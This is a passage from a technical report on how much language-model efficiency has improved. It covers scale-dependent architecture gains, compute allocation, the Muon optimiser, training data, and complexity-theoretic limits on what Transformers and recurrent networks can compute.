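Excluding the optimiser, these gains multiply to about 3.5. But when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all of these changes together, the older design needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Multiplying the separate gains also overestimates the total improvement from the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, to the modern design. It predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor is 7.9.

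Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. If the analogy holds, ablation overstates what each component contributed, because removing one part from a finished design also makes the others work together less well. But some of the discrepancy comes from how the gains were measured. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted through many model sizes, while the separate gains come from single training runs. Single runs give 2.7 for the combined change, much closer to 3.5.

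### A gain that grows with compute

An ablation at one size cannot reveal that a gain is scale-dependent. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is the clearest example of such a gain. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries what it has read forward in a fixed-length list of numbers. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same text. They took 1.9 as the irreducible loss and fitted the rest to a power of compute:

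LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer with older components: L − 1.9 = 74.9 / C^0.089

Modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

Suppose the older Transformer trains with compute C, and the LSTM needs C′ to reach the same loss. Setting the first two formulas equal gives

C′/C = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.33 / 13,000

The compute-equivalent gain therefore roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× when the loss was 3.4 above the floor and 29× when it was 2.5 above. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017, the year of the first Transformer, gives an advantage of about 77×.

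*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar, independent estimate for that year, based on the translation experiments in the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer, trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, did at least as well as an older model that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as much. The larger one, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, did about as well as a group of older models that took 1.2 × 10²¹, or 52 times as much.

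The exponents for the older and the modern Transformer differ by only 0.004, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern Transformer's gain as constant. If the small difference is real, the same calculation gives a gain of about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 2 at 10²² FLOP, so treating it as constant becomes less safe the further one extrapolates.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

A method can also waste more compute as it grows because its developers divide the compute badly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for choosing a model's size. Converted to the units used here, it recommends

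N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 parameters

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27 tokens

so that most additional compute goes into a bigger model. Two years later the Chinchilla paper concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training.

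Gundlach and colleagues use a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for a notable model of 2023. For that budget, Kaplan's rule gives 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the best split under the Chinchilla loss formula is 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 2.22 for the first model and 2.12 for the second. A developer using the better split could reach 2.22 with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is 3.7.

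The two rules nearly agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and diverge on either side, so this gain shrinks as compute approaches that level and grows beyond it. The table's values come from the rounded formulas, and the middle column applies when developers divide compute in the best way for both kinds of network.

| Training compute in FLOP | Older Transformer over LSTM | Chinchilla division over Kaplan division |
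|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 280 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400 | 3.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results into a history. At the 2023 budget, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule and a factor of 3.7 to the correction of that rule. The gains they treat as constant contribute a further factor of 2.6, including a literature estimate of 2 for mixtures of experts. The product is about 3,360. Dividing the credit by logarithms, which is natural because the factors multiply, gives the two scale-dependent changes 88 per cent. Their ICML 2026 abstract still gives 6,930, the total from an earlier version.

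They set out to explain a much-quoted estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their reconstruction falls short by a factor of 6.5, and the shortfall is far larger at small scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the period may be only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would bring in a decade. A lab with a small budget therefore gained much less from the same published ideas than one with a large budget.

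### The choice of reference

When an efficiency gain depends on compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year by the same method, with compute growing at the historical rate of 4.1× a year. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at 2× relative to a "dense" Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

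The 63 per cent arises because the gain over an LSTM grows roughly as the cube root of compute, so 4.1 times the compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6. Nobody in this example has a new idea after the first year. A trend measured against an old baseline is therefore a poor measure of how quickly researchers are finding better methods, and it would fall to zero if the developer stopped buying more compute.

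Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies this using figures from the earlier version of the study. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured as compute budgets grew. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain still came from the switch to Transformers. A later section discusses what this slowdown implies for AI systems that improve AI on fixed hardware.

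### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The largest LSTM in these experiments took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures extrapolate over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. If the altered curve still passes through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the gain throughout this range, so the explanation for the gain is more certain than its size.

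The LSTMs may also perform worse than they could. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate equally for both and checked that a second layer did not help. But in one test, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A full search might find other settings that help as much, and better-tuned LSTMs could have a steeper curve.

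A similar doubt applies to their finding that the optimiser doesn't affect the exponent. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports that, in a test on small Transformers, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.021 under AdamW and only 0.005 under SGD. That test used a batch size of one and a constant learning rate, which is far from normal practice, so it mainly shows that the optimiser's effect on the exponent depends on the set-up.

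Gundlach and colleagues seem to underestimate the gain from mixtures of experts. They assume a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain over dense models keeps growing with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, roughly half of the 22,000 to be explained, and almost all of that total would then depend on scale. It would also mean that the developer in the example above does improve each year relative to dense Transformers.

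Researchers who test only small models can easily miss methods like this. Sanderson and colleagues class mixtures of experts as "compute-dependent", and the compute-dependent methods they tested made their smaller model worse and merely matched the baseline on their larger one.

### Muon

Disagreements about tuning and scale are easiest to follow for a single component, and in the past two years researchers have tested the optimiser Muon more heavily than any other component. An optimiser is the rule that turns each batch of text into changes to the parameters. For every batch, the program computes a gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) moves each parameter against its gradient. AdamW, the standard choice for most of a decade, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of the gradient's square.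 It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts.

AdamW treats every parameter on its own, although most of them are entries in matrices. Muon works on a whole matrix at once. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, use this version, where G is the matrix of gradients:

1. Update a running average of the gradients, M ← 0.9M + 0.1G.
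2. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and call the result X.
3. Replace X by aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, and repeat this several times. (Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged.)
4. Rescale X so that a typical change is as large as AdamW's would be, and subtract it, times the learning rate, from the parameters. Also shrink the parameters slightly, which is called weight decay.

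A matrix stretches space by certain factors, called its singular values, along certain perpendicular directions. The third step, which is the unusual one, keeps the directions and replaces each singular value s with as + bs³ + cs⁵. *Muon* (2025), an early test of the method, uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, and applies the formula five times. If X starts with singular values of 0.995 and 0.0995, they become 0.70 and 0.71 respectively, so a direction that was a tenth as strong as the other in the gradient now gets about as large a step.

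This adds little arithmetic when batches are large. For an n × n matrix, each repetition takes three matrix products, or 6n³ FLOP, so five take 30n³. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B, so the five repetitions add a fraction 5n/B. With n = 4,096 and the batches of 25 million tokens that Khona and colleagues use, that is 0.08 per cent. They repeat the step sixteen times instead of five, which still adds under 0.3 per cent.

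**Tuning.** *Muon* reported that its optimiser needed 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's FLOP to reach any given loss, a gain of about 2×. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that such comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe halved the compute AdamW needed to reach the same loss on a model of 100 million parameters. They then tuned eleven optimisers separately, at several model sizes and amounts of data. No alternative beat AdamW by more than 1.4×, and the advantage of Muon and its relatives fell to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to these runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

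Small tuning mistakes matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, a 2 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a 40 per cent difference in compute. It gives rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage disappeared as the models grew when the rules were incorrect.

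Several of the original testers reached a similar view. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured a gain of only about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that holds the overall size of each matrix constant, the gain rose to 20–30 per cent and grew with longer training. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduced the behaviour of this kind of optimiser just by changing Muon's learning-rate schedule. So at least part of the shrinkage in the 2025 tests came from settings that no longer suited the larger models.

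The same problem affects improvements to Muon itself. According to *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), about 90 per cent of the reported benefit from one new form of weight decay disappears at small scale once the standard form is tuned equally carefully. The share that remains grows from about 10 to 21 per cent as the number of active parameters increases eightfold.

**Scale.** Muon seems to shift the curve of loss against compute without making it steeper. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted almost the same exponent, about 0.05, to both optimizers, and found that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss. Khona and colleagues compared the two on a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, using about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Muon still had the lower loss, with batches twice as large as AdamW's. That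 makes the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters less likely, though this was a different kind of network, and the comparison relied on a rule for transferring the learning rate instead of a full search. On benchmarks, the model trained with Muon averaged higher than AdamW's on coding tasks (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

Khona and colleagues think Muon's main strength is that it tolerates large batches. AdamW gets worse as batches grow, while Muon stays stable at up to 100 million tokens per batch, so more chips can work on each step. Batch size also changes the ranking among the newer optimisers. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), one relative of Muon reaches the lowest loss at 128,000 tokens per batch and another does at 2 million, even when the optimisers are tuned separately for each size.

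Using fewer FLOP does not always save time. Large training runs split matrices among chips, and Muon, unlike AdamW, has to bring the pieces together. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on small models. Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but its own calculations took up over half of the training time, and AdamW did better on language when both had equal training time. Better software can reduce this overhead, so these results partly reflect throughput.

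A lower pretraining loss may also fail to produce a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) took models pretrained with AdamW or Muon and trained them further on specific tasks. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better than the Muon models, and larger models reached this point with less data per parameter.

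Developers have still adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. With careful tuning, most measured gains are between factors of 1.1 and 1.6, which is well below the factor of 2 in the first reports but still worthwhile on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

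### The yearly pace

Progress can be estimated by adding up components or by measuring how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen across published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* took the second approach in 2024, fitting a statistical model to more than 200 language models, and estimated that the compute needed fell by about 3× a year. In February 2026 one of its authors, Anson Ho, put the current pace at about 10× a year in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. His estimate covers all of training, including the later phases that the earlier one left out, and concerns capabilities rather than loss.

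The interval is wide because the data are poor. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Simple methods can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used around a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times less compute. More elaborate methods depend on their assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, and Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. Ho's own figure is a judgement based on several estimates, most of them between 3× and 20× a year.

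A pace of 10× a year is also hard to explain by what researchers have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that pace the later model would be about a million times more efficient. Both are Transformers, and the differences between them don't seem large enough to produce that gain. Ho thinks scale dependence explains part of the gain and better training data explains the rest.

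### Better data

Ho thinks the best case for data is Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge argues that Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs vastly better because it was trained on more text, and that text was much closer to the tasks people test models on. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text, and the data-labelling firms Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits that the evidence is thin and proposes training an old and a new recipe on both an old and a new dataset, with equal compute, to see which change matters more.

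*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0. Switching from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) to the 2025 recipe (OLMo 2's) cut it by a factor of 3.7.

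These two gains do not multiply either. Their product is 44×, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, or only 15× over six years. They describe the effects of data and recipe as mostly independent because adding the two explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in scores need not multiply in compute, and when measured in compute, the new recipe contributed little once the new data was in place.

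This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results. They trained all their networks on the same text and measured loss on that text, so their experiments could not have detected a benefit from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their 3.7× leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest item in the other study. And 10¹⁹ FLOP is too little compute for some of the newer components to matter. Patel and Han think the main value of model research was to make very large training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

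The 12× may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from careful selection. A large one needs so much text that strict selection would force it to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until no filtering is best. The result also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a 2020 dataset with many scientific papers, patents and program code, did much worse than the web pages used in 2019, probably because the tests contain mostly ordinary English prose. The order might well be different on programming tests.

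Small-scale evidence suggests that better data does more to raise benchmark scores, while better architecture does more to lower loss. Nobody has published the same comparison at the scale of current frontier models. Ho notes that capabilities improved during the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than scale-dependent methods can.

Part of the gain from data comes from compute that was spent training another model and is counted elsewhere. In distillation, a small model trains on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, a more than thirtyfold gain if one ignores the compute used to train the teacher. Machine-written training text can work in the same way. This lets a developer reach a known level of capability with far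 less compute, but as Ho points out, it does not by itself let a developer whose largest model used 10²⁵ FLOP surpass that model's capabilities with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

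## Tasks that a method provably cannot do

For a few simple tasks, mathematicians can prove that a method fails on any budget, without training anything. Suppose that a sequence starts with two random bits and that every later bit repeats the one two places back. Only four sequences are possible: 0000…, 1111…, 0101… and 1010…. A predictor that sees only the previous bit cannot tell a constant sequence from an alternating one. If it forecasts a repeat with probability q, its average loss per bit is

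−½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = ½, where it equals 1 bit. More parameters, more data and longer training do not lower this minimum. A predictor that sees the two previous bits has zero loss after the start, so going from one visible bit to two is a ceiling gain.

### Fixed memory

A predictor that sees one bit at a time could also succeed by remembering the previous bit. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM do this, but their memory has a fixed size. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on such networks using the simple task of reading a random string and then repeating it.

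When the network starts to repeat the string, all its information about the string is in its memory. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible contents, so the network can give at most 2^m different answers. There are D^L strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so the share it repeats correctly is at most 2^m / D^L. For example, a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so this memory can hold about 2,050 of them. For a random string of 2,100 tokens, the chance of a correct copy is at most 2⁻⁷⁸⁰.

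The theorem restricts only the size of the memory. It holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, and it relies on no unproved conjecture. It does not apply to a Transformer, which stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that finds the previous occurrence of the last few tokens and outputs the token that followed. Its width needs to grow only logarithmically with the string's length.

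They also trained both kinds of network to copy strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. The recurrent networks failed almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the Transformers got worse gradually. The recurrent networks failed because they hadn't learned a general way of copying, not because of the memory limit in the theorem. Even the memory in the example above has room for 6,800 random letters, and the test strings had at most 1,000.

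A lower loss does not guarantee a higher ceiling on every task. When both were trained on ordinary text, recurrent Mamba models had a lower loss than Pythia Transformers of similar size, but Jelassi and colleagues found the Mamba models much worse at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt.

### Fixed depth

Transformers have trouble with a different task. Five cups stand in a row, and each of n instructions rearranges them. The task is to give the final order. A person who follows the instructions one at a time needs n steps. A team can do it faster, because two consecutive rearrangements combine into one. The team combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 20 rounds for a million instructions. Tracking the values of variables as a program swaps them is the same problem, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers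 Express?* (2023) compares it to working out who "the child of the enemy of Ann" is.

A Transformer works on all the tokens at once, but it has a fixed number of layers however long the list is. Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. Two classes of problems matter here, and in both the size may grow only as a power of the input length n:

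- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the numbers inside it have a length proportional to log n bits, where n is the number of tokens. Each layer mainly sums over all the tokens, and threshold gates can add n such numbers in a fixed number of stages, so a fixed number of layers makes a circuit of fixed depth. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹ (*LED*, 2026).

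Tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹. This follows from a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986, which *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) uses. Barrington's proof turns a circuit into a list of rearrangements of the cups. A gate that outputs 0 becomes a list that leaves the cups where they were, and a gate that outputs 1 becomes a list that moves all five in a cycle. The list for "A and B" performs A, performs B, undoes A, and then undoes B. If either A or B does nothing, the other is done and undone, so the cups end where they started. If both are suitable five-cup cycles, the result is another five-cup cycle. Each level of the circuit makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth proportional to log n gives a list whose length is a power of n. A fixed-depth threshold circuit that could track five cups could therefore solve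 every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal. The construction fails with four cups or fewer, because repeating it eventually leaves the cups where they started.

The impossibility for Transformers therefore depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. It needs no conjecture if the precision is also fixed, because then, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a Transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, whose circuits have AND and OR gates instead of threshold gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether the number of ones in their input is odd. They therefore cannot track even two cups that either swap or stay put at each step, since the cups' final positions depend on whether the number of swaps is odd.

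Such theorems depend on the details of the arithmetic. In 2025 Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved that a large class of recurrent networks cannot tell odd from even, because their updates can shrink the numbers in memory but not flip their sign. The proof assumed exact multiplication, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes a network of this class that recognises strings of even length by exploiting rounding errors.

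The same paper trained networks of 275 million parameters to track as many as 256 changes to a set of variables. When the changes included swaps, the Transformers did not fully learn the task even at the lengths used in training. A recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet did learn it, and the version whose updates can flip signs kept working up to about ten times the training length. In theory, this version can track any finite set of states, including the five cups. But its memory has a fixed size, so it cannot copy long strings, which a Transformer can do.

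The Transformers also failed on longer versions of the easiest task, in which no variable ever changes its initial value, although according to the theory a Transformer can do this at any length. As with copying, the trained models did less than the architecture allows.

### The conjectures in December 2026

If other conjectures are true, more tasks are out of reach for a fixed-depth Transformer. This table combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal and *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n bits, and P is the class it can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly.

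| Task | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Tracking five cups, or evaluating a logical formula | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network | TC⁰ ≠ L |
| Deciding whether a set of if-then rules leads to a contradiction | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Boolean satisfiability | TC⁰ ≠ NP |

Each class on the right contains the one above it, so the assumptions are safer in the lower rows. If someone proved that TC⁰ = NC¹, Transformers might be able to track five cups, but the limits in the other rows could still hold.

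All four assumptions are still open. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026, treats the first as a conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science, including a proof that random choices add nothing to what L can solve, but none separates TC⁰ from NC¹ or shows that they are equal. The refutation of the exponential-time hypotheses in October doesn't affect these limits, because it concerns how long satisfiability takes, not how deep a circuit has to be. But it shows that a conjecture can be false even when many other results rely on it.

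Two proofs from November are more relevant. Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. But Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, since ordinary circuits may be more powerful than algebraic ones. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication also contained the first lower bound on general circuits to grow faster than the length of the input, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026). The bound is for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. A circuit of fixed depth can do this by comparing every pair at once, so the bound does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹ either.

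A proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ might still come soon. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that it would be enough to modestly strengthen the kind of lower bound researchers already have for fixed-depth threshold circuits.

### Written steps and more depth

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem applies only to a Transformer that has to answer at once. A Transformer that can read its own earlier output can write down the order of the cups after every instruction. Each new order depends only on the last one and the next instruction, so a few layers are enough to compute it, and the model doesn't need the extra depth it would need to answer at once.

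*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* generalizes this. With T written steps, a Transformer of fixed depth and precision, whose width grows as log n, can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, each step records the output of one gate, and attention retrieves that gate's inputs from earlier in the text. The proof does not rely on an unproven conjecture. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations and evaluating circuits, especially in models with few layers.

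The ceiling depends on the number of steps. If the number is proportional to log n, the limit is still TC⁰, according to *LED*. A number proportional to n is enough to simulate any machine with finitely many states, including the five cups, according to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). If the number can grow as any power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts. Reasoning models are trained to use such steps, so their gains come from both a higher ceiling and more computation per question.

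Extra layers can also remove the limit for five cups. Suppose each token holds one instruction. In the first layer, each token looks up the instruction one place back and combines it with its own. The following layers do the same with the combined instructions at distances of two, four, eight and so on. After r layers, each token holds the combined effect of the last 2^r instructions, so a depth proportional to log n is enough for n instructions. Twenty layers can handle a million instructions, while the written method takes a million steps.

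Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that these problems need sequential computation, which more parallel computation cannot replace. The if-then rules in the table are an example, since each conclusion may depend on the one before. The formal argument assumes that P contains problems outside TC, the class that allows the depth of a threshold circuit to grow as any fixed power of log n. Whether it does is also still an open question. The paper notes that its argument covers the general case of each problem, so typical instances might still have fast parallel solutions.

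If the hypothesis is right, the formula C = u × p × H from the start of this report leaves out how many calculations can be done one after another. A thousand chips running for one hour and one chip running for a thousand hours give the same H, but only the second can carry out a chain of calculations that takes a thousand hours.

Even models that can write intermediate steps fail on long inputs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models. All did well when a program only assigned fixed values to variables. When the program swapped variables or added to their existing values, the models' accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. No theorem explains this, because a model that writes out enough steps can in principle do both tasks at any length.

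### The exhaustive-search objection

One can object that unlimited compute removes every ceiling. The argument goes as follows:

1. For a given task, a program can check in finite time whether a proposed solution is correct.
2. A correct solution exists, so some program prints it.
3. A computer can try every program. It runs the first for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, so that a program that never stops doesn't hold up the others.
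4. With enough compute, this search reaches a program that prints a correct solution, and the checker recognises it.
5. So no result is out of reach at every amount of compute, and a ceiling gain is just a compute-efficiency gain over exhaustive search.

Steps 2 to 4 are sound, but step 1 limits the argument to certain tasks. A program can check a formal proof or a solution to a puzzle, but it cannot check whether a forecast of unseen text will have a low loss or, without a trial, whether a drug is safe. It also cannot test a rule for tracking cups on every possible list of instructions, because there are infinitely many lists, although it could check a proof that the rule works.

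The argument's mistake is in step 5. Steps 1 to 4 show that some method reaches the result, but a ceiling limits one particular method. A recurrent network with 32,000 bits of memory cannot copy 2,100 random tokens, even if a search through all programs would find one that can.

This reply works only if there is a reasonable way to decide what counts as the same method. With a narrow enough definition, every improvement is a ceiling gain. "AdamW for 1,000 steps" has a limit that "AdamW for 2,000 steps" can exceed. With a wide enough definition, almost no ceilings are left:

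| What may grow with the input | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|
| Nothing, in a recurrent network | Copying strings that exceed its memory |
| Width, as a power of n, in a Transformer | Tracking five cups, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Depth as well, as a power of log n | Drawing conclusions from if-then rules, if TC ≠ P |
| Written steps, as a power of n | Boolean satisfiability, if P ≠ NP |
| Anything, including the choice of program | Tasks that no program can do, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop |

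The second row's condition on width is necessary because a network of exponential width could store the answer to every possible input in a table and would need very little depth. So for fixed-depth Transformers, "at any amount of computation" means any amount that grows as a power of the input length.

A better way to define a method is by which quantities its developers choose in advance to increase when they have more compute, and which they leave fixed. By this definition, "AdamW for 1,000 steps" is not a separate method, since developers with a larger budget train for longer. A one-bit window is a real limit if the developers only add parameters and data.

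By this standard, the theorem about depth is limited. It shows that if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, every Transformer that answers at once has some list of instructions that is too long for it, but a Transformer with more layers may still handle that list. Developers usually add layers as their models grow, and 16 layers of the kind described above can cover 65,536 instructions. On a benchmark with shorter lists than that, the theorem sets no ceiling for Transformers as a family. The theorem about memory has the same limitation if developers enlarge the memory along with the model.

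### Impossible and unaffordable

These theorems do not rule out a result that would take 10⁴⁰ FLOP. That is about 3 × 10¹⁵ times Beam's training compute, and a hundred million B200 chips at their peak rate would need 1.4 billion years to perform it. But halving the required compute about 51 times would bring it within Beam's budget. If methods kept improving tenfold a year, the pace that Anson Ho estimates, this would take between 15 and 16 years, though nobody knows whether that pace can last. Compute-efficiency gains alone can overcome a practical limit of this kind, but no such gain would help the predictor that sees only one bit.

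Exhaustive search needs far more compute than that. There are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits. Even if testing each one took a single FLOP, 10⁴⁰ FLOP would only cover programs of up to about 132 bits, or 16 characters. A program of 2,000 characters has 16,000 bits, so the search would have to test about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ candidates. The objection is therefore correct about what is computable, but it doesn't affect what any developer could do.

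A proof that something is possible can be just as remote from practice. For example, satisfiability algorithms refuted the exponential-time hypotheses, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of them will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical satisfiability programs use.

An impossibility proof can also have no practical effect. A Transformer with 45 layers of the kind described above could track the cups through 3.5 × 10¹³ instructions, which is more than the number of tokens in Beam's training run. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, it would still fail on some longer list, but nobody will ever give it a list that long. For most tasks people want models to do, no theorem of either kind exists, and researchers have to estimate ceilings from training curves.

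## Ceilings measured in training

A scaling curve estimates the ceiling if its formula includes a limit. Two studies from autumn 2025 fitted such curves to different stages of training. One examined pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and kept the text fixed. The other examined reinforcement learning and kept the model and the practice problems fixed.

### Unlimited compute on a fixed dataset

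In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They chose this setting because the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent.

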